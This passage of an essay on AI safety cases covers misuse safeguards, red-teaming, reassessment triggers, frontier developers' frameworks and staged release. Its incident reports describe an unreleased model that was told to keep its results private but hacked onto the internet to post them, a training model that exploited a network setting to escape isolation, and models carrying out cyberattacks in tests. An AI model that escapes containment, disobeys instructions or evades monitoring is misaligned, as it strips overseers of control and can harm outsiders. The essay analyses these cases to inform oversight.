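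The argument weakens as models improve. When a model is far below the threshold, it matters little if the testers missed some of its ability. When a model is close to the threshold, a small mistake or better tools built after release can reverse the conclusion. When a model is above the threshold, the developer can't use the argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI described its models in 2025 as on the cusp of its High threshold, and that Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for a new model the same year. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

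A developer can still use an inability argument for one harm after losing it for another. Where that argument no longer works, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the safety case on safeguards instead. The developer accepts that the model could do serious damage and argues that refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits keep people from using it that way. This argument requires much more evidence, because the developer has to show that the safeguards work against people trying to get around them.

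The remaining option is to argue that the developer can trust the model not to cause harm even when it has the chance. This matters most for loss of control. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is examining such an argument. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes the four claims that a team of six from Apollo will test over four months: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

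The last claim supports the third. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, the absence of recorded attempts would be weak evidence that it made none. OpenAI therefore measures how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

Developers combine these arguments. OpenAI relies on isolation during training, then relies more on alignment once the model has wider access. Even an argument about filters requires some trust in the model. Clymer and colleagues include the claim that the model behaves in testing as it will in use, because a model that hid its abilities from the testers would make the filters look better than they are.

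### An example for one release

Clymer and colleagues work through an entire safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that could give beginners real help in causing large-scale harm. Because the model is capable of giving this help, the developer has to rely on safeguards. The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than an agreed amount of risk.

The developer hires a red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each member of the red team tries to get useful answers to them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the model would give without safeguards). The results are plotted as a curve for each person, showing how many requests they got through in a given number of hours.

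The developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would slow the red team down and make the results erratic. In the main test, the system notifies red teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer uses this measurement to set the added time.

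The developer then needs to know whether that much effort would deter attackers. Clymer and colleagues use estimates of how long beginners are willing to spend on an attempt and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. They define an attempt as more than two weeks of work by someone with less than $30,000. The model shortens this work, but the safeguards make it take longer. The developer estimates the added risk by comparing the result with a world in which the assistant was never released.

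The red team keeps working after release, so the estimate changes as people discover new ways around the safeguards. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict the model before the risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues assume this takes up to a month, a figure they call arbitrary. The case has to show that risk would stay acceptable during that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

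Suppose, using invented and much simplified numbers, that the developer will accept at most 5 units of added expected harm a year. Without safeguards, the model would add 24 units a year. The red team's results suggest that an eighth of this, or 3 units, would get past the safeguards. The developer pessimistically assumes that the safeguards will fail completely for one month in the year. Eleven months at the protected rate add 2.75 units, and one month at the unprotected rate adds 2. The total of 4.75 is below the limit, so the developer releases the model.

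A few weeks later, the developer has trained the same model further to handle longer tasks, without changing any safeguards. Without safeguards, the new version would add 32 units of harm a year instead of 24.

| Claim | Evidence for the first release | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Only beginners on one route to harm get serious help | Capability tests, review of other routes | Needs new tests, since a better model may help specialists or open another route |
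| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask | The specialists' set of requests | Needs review, since attackers can now hand over longer tasks |
| The red team is more skilled than a beginner | The team's record and pay | Stands |
| The model behaves in testing as it does in use | Tests of whether it recognises an evaluation | Needs new evidence, since training can change behaviour |
| A banned user can't easily get a new account | Separate test of identity checks | Stands while the checks stay the same |
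| Only an eighth of the harm gets through | Red-team results | Needs at least a partial repeat |
| The developer can respond within a month | Drills and staffing | Stands |
| Added harm stays below 5 units | The calculation above | Fails |

The last claim fails even if the safeguards work as well as before, so examining the safeguards alone would not reveal the problem. An eighth of 32 is 4 units a year, so eleven protected months add about 3.67 units and the unprotected month adds 2.67, for a total of 6.33. The developer could get back under the limit by responding within a week, which brings the total down to 4.54, or by improving the filters until less than about 8% of the harm gets through.

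Three of the eight claims still hold, but they are mostly about people and procedures. The developer has to repeat the capability tests and the red-teaming, which probably take the longest. If it had instead kept the model and loosened its filters, the capability tests would still be valid, but it would have to repeat the red-teaming. A developer that knows which claims depend on which parts of the system can avoid some repeated work, though how much depends on what it changed.

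Short release cycles also make it harder to finish repairs within the month allowed. A developer that releases models a week apart, as OpenAI has done, would have a second model to defend before the deadline for fixing the first.

### Keeping the case up to date

In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case stays largely the same after a system passes its checks, until the next design change. Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, argue that AI systems lack this stability. For example, a supplier may change its model without notice, leaving a company that built a product on it with a safety case for a system it no longer runs.

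One proposed remedy is a dynamic safety case, which links claims to tests and monitoring that run continuously. If a result moves outside its allowed range, software flags the claim that depends on it. Lee and colleagues propose a version in which each round of testing updates the case automatically. Their design includes a tool for outside reviewers to check that the evidence is genuine, and a registry where oversight bodies can compare versions. They tried their general approach on a system that helps a government assess bids for contracts, which differs greatly from a frontier model.

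Engineers have built parts of this for other kinds of AI. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, describes a car system called SMIRK, which pairs a safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the system's training data. The review also covers a programme that monitors medical imaging AI across several hospitals, where specialists follow up on the findings. Another design connects monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation.

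A developer with little time may benefit most from finding out what an update affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies the parts of a case that an update or a persistent alert has undermined. Engineers label each piece of evidence in advance with the effort needed to produce it again, and the method uses those labels to prioritise what to redo. This would automate the work done by hand in the third column of the table.

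Automatic tests can keep only some claims in a safety case current. Software can rerun a hacking test overnight and compare the score with a limit. It is much harder to automate checks of whether the test still resembles what attackers do, or whether the threat model has missed a route to harm. If the overnight tests all pass, a developer may feel reassured about a claim that nobody has examined for months.

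No frontier developer is publicly known to run a full dynamic safety case, though OpenAI has some of the components. According to Help Net Security, by August 2026 OpenAI aimed to have its monitoring raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a possible problem. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This process can stop a model quickly, but it doesn't identify which claims in a safety case are no longer true.

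### OpenAI's guidelines and Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 followed several incidents in which its agents got past their restrictions. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The documentation for reinforcement learning has to address alignment, containment and monitoring.

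For alignment, the developer should use both AI agents and people to find faulty training tasks, because a model rewarded for cheating learns to cheat. It should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the developer will stop. The software that grades the model shouldn't have access to its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose a useful source of evidence. For containment, the developer attacks its own isolation systems and keeps records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. For monitoring, a training run pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time.

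The guidelines also set out who can stop a run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes the process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent view of the risk, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI counts safety in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a problem emerges that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

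Most of these are good practices, but together they aren't a safety case in Buhl and colleagues' sense, because a developer could review its training tasks, write a dissent and get three signatures without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants the company to count any attempt by a model to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it.

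In September, OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal. By 18 November it wrote that it had introduced them, along with a safety review before each stage from research to external deployment. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI wrote complete cases in those seven weeks or now uses the term for the structured documentation it described in September. Apollo's reports should make this easier to judge. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

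According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of developers' plans, Anthropic has committed to writing an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's first risk report on sabotage, from October 2025, covered its model Claude Opus 4. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It judged the overall risk very low but not negligible.

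The report therefore combined a trust argument with an inability argument, and the inability argument will weaken as models improve. Unlike OpenAI's guidelines, the report commits the company to a public conclusion about a particular model, which outsiders can challenge. But "very low" is a looser standard than a numerical limit, and readers can't tell from it what result would have stopped the release.

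### Can a safety case make a dangerous system look safe?

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is dangerous, and to become more confident in its safety only when serious attempts fail.

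The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft but had missed the dangers in its design. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the British government, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years.

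An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If earlier models have been in use for a year without a catastrophe, a team under pressure to release may treat the next safety case as a formality, even though that record is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety". They come from the field that developed safety cases, and their main complaint is that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and the evidence is often that testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, rather than because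 it didn't fail in testing, which is one step among many.

For AI, those earlier decisions might include what to leave out of the training data, or whether to avoid a design that performs better but hides the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers usually recommend safety cases because other industries use them, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

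Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer's earlier work on safety cases, but Clymer did say there that the work focused on deployment decisions and that developers could adapt the framework to training. OpenAI's guidelines now make a similar adaptation, six months after the criticism appeared. They don't fully answer the criticism, because they start with reinforcement learning, after the developer has chosen the model's design and most of its training data. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because a decision at one stage can create a danger at another.

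Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and would have developers concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant for gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so they take his complaint as a criticism of the AI versions. They give a similar answer to Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that a developer needs only one compelling case, after which "testing can stop". British defence rules, however, expect engineers to keep re-evaluating a system until it leaves service.

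Greenblatt's point still partly holds despite this reply. A method can be sound in theory and still encourage bad habits when a company uses it in a hurry. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the long-standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance, since good ones are hard to write and review. Ziosi and colleagues worry that new safety practices for frontier AI don't fully match established risk management and may even undermine it.

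Safety case defenders' best answer to confirmation bias is to assign someone to try to prove the case wrong. Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument makes this easier, because a reviewer can attack a particular step instead of a general impression. Clymer and colleagues want a red team with good incentives to succeed, and OpenAI wants a written dissent. The dissent resembles what some researchers call a risk case, which argues for the opposite conclusion and is read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are wary of risk cases because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

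All of this depends on people who are free to disagree. A dissenting colleague works for the same company and faces the same release date, though a single worried leader can still use the veto. An outside reviewer is more independent but usually knows less about the system.

### Evidence that safety cases help, and what they cost

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, found few empirical studies of their effectiveness, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of measuring rare accidents. Most practitioners in an earlier survey considered safety cases effective, and British industry regards them as good practice. These endorsements are limited evidence, because people who write safety cases have reasons to think well of them, and the organisations that had to approve the Nimrod's safety case were also satisfied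 with it.

A fair test of safety cases would compare similar projects with and without them and count the serious faults each project found before and after release. As with threat modelling in general, the results would be evidence about ordinary faults, not catastrophes.

The evidence on time is also weak. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security standards, which came before the September guidelines, required substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. The company also estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These are OpenAI's own figures. A safety case for training would rely on this security and monitoring, but OpenAI would incur these costs and delays even if it never wrote one.

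Staff would have to spend hours writing, disputing and reviewing the safety case, and a finished model or a training run might have to wait days for approval. OpenAI has said that its new requirements as a whole slow its releases, but it has not separated the effect of the safety case from that of the safeguards. Any time savings are also unmeasured. A developer that can reuse three claims out of eight saves time only if it would otherwise have checked those three again.

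## When in development is the analysis done, and what makes a developer repeat it?

A developer can safely reuse a claim from an earlier safety case only if it knows when somebody last checked the claim and what has changed since. Frontier safety frameworks set the timing of the analysis with gates, points in development that work may pass only after a review. Between gates, developers repeat the analysis in response to triggers, events such as an incident or a jump in a model's abilities.

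### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company uses the same four protections at every stage: the model's alignment, sandboxes (isolated computing environments), safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring.

During research, the review must establish what a model could reach or damage while it trains. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts through software tools, Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). OpenAI has also built Control Room, a system that can stop any of these jobs. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that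 number still has permission. If a monitoring system triggers a shutdown, Control Room blocks all the job's later requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses permission.

OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because research teams change their code all the time, so a hurried team would find it hard to get around a stop order. But the software can only confirm that a job has permission. Somebody still has to notice when the reasoning behind the approval no longer holds and withdraw the approval.

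At the internal deployment stage, OpenAI's staff can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's code, infrastructure and Slack messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Isolation offers little protection when a model has that much access, so OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment, protections built into its systems, and live monitoring. It mainly looks for the model getting around security limits, leaking data, or sending sensitive information where it shouldn't go.

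A review before public release would come too late for dangers that arise while a model is used inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was instructed to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on a public website. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. Staff also work with versions of a model that lack the usual refusals, so a malicious employee or an intruder could do more with an internal model than with the public one.

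Before external deployment, developers also analyse what millions of outside users could do with the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company judges whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests for indirect signs of a dangerous ability, with the warning level fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then looks at slower evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. It treats any single measurement as a lower bound on the model's ability,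 because better tools or prompts may later get more out of the model.

If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. These conditions connect the release decision to the triggers for repeating the analysis, because they give later teams something specific to watch for.

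A gate of this kind covers only the harms that the framework tracks. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk had to be measurable and meet criteria much like the Frontier Model Forum's. The abilities to work alone for long periods and to undermine safeguards didn't yet qualify, so OpenAI listed them as areas for research. Fifteen months later, OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The May 2026 framework includes levels for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

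### Anthropic's reports and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Since rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and one report can cover several models, including some not available to the public. The August report ran to 186 pages and discussed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5 (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger one heavily, for tasks such as writing software.

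This schedule suits internal deployment, where a model may do months of work without a launch that would prompt a system card. It also lets Anthropic revise its assessments publicly. In August the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, citing incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. But Anthropic can't rely on scheduled reports to clear a model that appears between them. For example, it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 about twelve weeks after the August report and had to assess them separately.

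Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. It lists changes to the company's rules since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be sensible, but they make it harder to compare conclusions between reports, because both the model and the standard have changed.

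Outsiders have disagreed about how much these reports can establish. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. He also relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's separate framework for complying with the law contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's commitments about internal use depend on a policy that it can rewrite by itself.

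Google DeepMind ties its reviews more closely to thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, it reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant level. It extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. An internal model with some other worrying ability might therefore face a less formal review at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, where every model should be reviewed before staff can use it.

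These policies are still changing. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI was looking to revise its Preparedness Framework. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish, says the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary doesn't make clear which part, so it's weak evidence about what Anthropic now has to do.

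### What sets off a new analysis

The table sorts the triggers by the kind of change that sets them off.

| Trigger | An example of a rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in capability | OpenAI reassesses a released model if further training materially changes its abilities | An ability that nobody tests |
| More training compute | Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after each sixfold increase in effective compute | Gains from better tools, prompts or data |
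| New tools or access | OpenAI reassesses if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk | Many small extensions of access |
| An incident | OpenAI reassesses after a serious incident | Harm that nobody notices |
| Elapsed time | OpenAI considers an update every six months, and Anthropic reports every three to six | Models that come and go between two dates |

Computing power was once the most precise of these triggers. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, one sign that a model needed a full assessment was a fourfold increase in "effective" compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as the number of calculations. Developers liked this measure because they could calculate it before training. It has become a poorer guide as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning and from the tools around it. For example, new tools may let a coding agent do much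 more with the same training.

A capability trigger can stop work long before release. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it extended live monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluations, to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI had also paused many research jobs after the Hugging Face break-in, and it assessed each one before letting it resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure environments, which kept the pause from delaying the work needed to end it.

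Incidents prompted much of the new analysis at OpenAI in 2026. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and got limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few connections open after the Hugging Face incident for services such as logging and authentication. When it set AI agents to attack these services, they found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI then resumed training with no internet access.

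An incident therefore leads investigators to faults beyond the one that caused it. However, the other weaknesses had existed without triggering anything, and OpenAI learned about them only because a model had escaped. A developer that waits for incidents also learns mostly about failures small enough for it to survive.

A time-based trigger is meant to catch whatever the other triggers miss. OpenAI's framework commits the company to deciding every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under European rules.

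At OpenAI's current pace, the six-month check may rarely matter. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so the older model never reached its first check as the company's leading model. The new model had to go through its own review, which partly overlaps with that check. But people can keep using an older model after its successor comes out, and attackers keep finding new uses for it. A rule limited to the most capable models sets no fixed date for reviewing the older one again.

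OpenAI can also run what it calls light-touch evaluations, which are quicker tests of whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. The release of an updated model is one possible reason to run them. Under the framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run these tests, so they are optional.

### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in Europe and California, but still regards the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing its most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework defines a severe risk as one that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is fairly low. The imaginary safety case in Buhl and colleagues' paper started at 1,000 deaths.

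In Europe, the AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. A signatory has to give the EU's AI Office its safety framework, and a report on each model around the time it puts the model on the market, and then keep that report up to date. The six-month check and its exemptions come from the Code, as does the yearly assessment of whether the framework is still adequate. OpenAI has promised to publish the reasons for any material change to its framework within 30 days.

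California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment as well as release. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and they have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though it's legally unclear what would count as breaking one, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

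California's law mostly requires a developer to state its rules, follow them and disclose the results. It doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to pause at a fixed test score, but a promise to consider a pause "as appropriate" commits the company to very little. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department some reason to keep the promises vague.

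### Making the analysis fast enough

A developer that redid the whole analysis for every model would not finish in time. Murray and colleagues needed weeks or months to collect experts' estimates for a single cybercrime scenario. Developers therefore try to separate the parts of the analysis that depend on the model from the parts that don't.

Descriptions of attackers and the steps they must complete change fairly slowly. If most amateurs fail at a particular laboratory technique without help, that remains true when a new chatbot is released, though the chatbot may change how many succeed with its help. OpenAI's assessments draw on information that doesn't depend on the model, including outside research, market analyses and reviews of published studies. The company can reuse this material for several models in a row, provided that someone checks whether events, such as a price cut, have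 made it out of date.

Evidence about older models can also apply to new ones, though it goes out of date faster. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do, partly because it has found nothing of the kind in its earlier models. This is reasonable evidence if the company trains the new models in much the same way, so the report includes a separate claim about the training processes it used. Anthropic also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. For another claim, it has to argue that its threat modelling is sufficient, which it can't do by repeating last year's tests.

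Automated tests take little effort to repeat, so a developer can run them on every new model and reserve expert analysis for large or puzzling changes. OpenAI follows roughly this order, using automated evaluations first and then slower evidence to check them. But a new ability that none of the tests covers won't prompt anyone to call the experts.

Some expert work is also being automated. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could match the combined findings of its hundreds of bug bounty participants on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. It had compared its automated system with bug bounties run against its biological weapons filters between April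 and September.

If the result holds up, Anthropic can test a changed filter without organising another bounty. But the company set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. The system also has a narrower purpose than a threat model, because it searches for ways past a filter Anthropic already has, for a harm it already knows about.

A developer can also save time by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes done this without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule the possibility out. The developer then doesn't have to settle a difficult scientific question before release, but it has to provide the stronger safeguards, which may turn out to be unnecessary. This works as long as those safeguards are ready when they are needed, which at the Critical level is during training.

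### How small updates add up

A developer can most quickly justify an update by arguing that it's no riskier than a model the developer has already assessed. The European Code allows a version of this argument, under which a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it creates no new route to harm, scores no higher on quick tests beyond a negligible margin, and has no other known difference that would raise the risk. Developers would waste a lot of effort if they had to study every minor correction from scratch.

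The argument fails if each update is compared only with the one before it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a full study puts a model's risk at 60 and the developer has set a limit of 100. Each update raises the risk by 5%, but the quick tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than 6%, so each update looks the same as the model before it.

| Updates since the full study | Risk | Rise over the previous model | Rise since the full study |
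|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 63.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 66.2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 76.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 97.7 | 5% | 63% |
| 11 | 102.6 | 5% | 71% |

The eleventh update takes the risk past the limit, but it passes the comparison as easily as the first. With an update every two weeks, the risk would exceed the limit after 22 weeks, so even a strict six-month check would come too late.

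The developer can avoid this by comparing every update with the last model it studied in full. It could require a new study once the total rise exceeds 30%. The sixth update would then trigger one, when the risk is about 80 and still some way below the limit. The Code has a safeguard of this sort. It requires the reference model either to have been through a full assessment or to have been on the market before the Code appeared. OpenAI's exemption for unchanged models likewise measures change since the last update of the safety report.

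A fixed reference point helps only with what the tests measure. Suppose a new version is 5% more capable of causing harm, 5% more people try to misuse it, and loosened filters let 5% more of their requests through. If the risk is the product of the three, it rises by nearly 16%, while a test of the model alone shows a rise of 5%. Different teams may well have approved the three changes, each reasonably judging its own to be small, so somebody has to be responsible for the total.

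### Scoring the written frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published a comparison of what twelve companies had committed to. They scored each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between that hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance (the rules about who decides and who checks), where it would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve because other industries have already worked out how to do it. By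 contrast, nobody has yet developed all the methods that a good analysis of frontier AI risks would need.

Under the standard they used for a go/no-go decision, a company should say in advance how much risk it will accept. It should also choose a measurable sign that risk is rising and a measurable level of protection it must then reach, and promise to pause development or deployment if it can't reach that level. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as a pause, and left it unclear who had the final say. Some measured their risk against that of competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

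Most companies also scored close to zero on committing, in their frameworks, to look for risks they didn't already know about. A developer with this gap can repeat its analysis on time for every model and still examine the same short list of harms.

These figures depend on SaferAI's view of good risk management. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and scorers with other priorities would have weighted them differently. The study credits a company for having a commitment, even if the commitment is poor. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and OpenAI's second framework. The second OpenAI framework specifies some dates and exemptions, but its phrase "may from time to time" is the sort of wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised.

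A score for a written policy also doesn't measure what the company does. Anthropic had the highest score, but its models still attacked other organisations' systems during tests. A company with a vague policy might have an excellent safety team that stops work whenever it has doubts. Assessing a company's practice requires comparing its policy with particular decisions: which reviews took place, what the reviewers objected to, and whether a launch date changed as a result.

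The evaluators now working inside OpenAI could provide some of this evidence. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations. Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance.

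OpenAI replied that such assessments have no established standards, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an engineer might mention that a team skipped a review.

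## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

A team can complete every review on schedule and still miss a fault, because no set of tests fully matches what people will do with a model. Staged release limits the damage from these faults, since only a few people are using the model when the first ones appear. Companies roll out ordinary software updates gradually for much the same reason.

AI developers also use staged release to give defenders time to prepare before everyone has the same abilities. This can conflict with the search for faults, because defenders may not use the model in the same ways as later users.

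### From internal use to open weights

A full sequence has five steps, though developers often skip or combine some of them.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use | Some of the developer's staff | All use of the model | Anything the model has already done outside the company |
| Vetted testers | Outside specialists chosen to look for problems | Each tester's access | What the testers have learned |
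| Restricted customers | Approved organisations | Each customer's access | Answers that customers have kept, such as lists of software flaws |
| General availability | Anyone with an account | Everyone's access, though customers who rely on the model will object | The same, on a much larger scale |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy of the weights | Almost nothing | Every copy already downloaded |

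The developer can withdraw access at every step except the last, when it publishes the weights. After that, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, train away its refusals and ignore later corrections. Theft of the weights has nearly the same result, so the earlier steps are reversible only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

Withdrawing access to a model doesn't undo what has already happened. After OpenAI's long-running model posted test results to a public contest, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. This leak was harmless, but a stolen password would have been just as hard to recall.

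### How many failures can a small trial find?

Suppose a developer lets 1,000 people try a model and each of them uses it for 20 sessions, which gives 20,000 sessions. If a failure has the same chance p of occurring in every session, and the sessions don't affect one another, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every session goes well. The table applies the formula to four failures. The last column assumes that the developer then releases the model to a million people who use it just as often, for a total of 20 million sessions.

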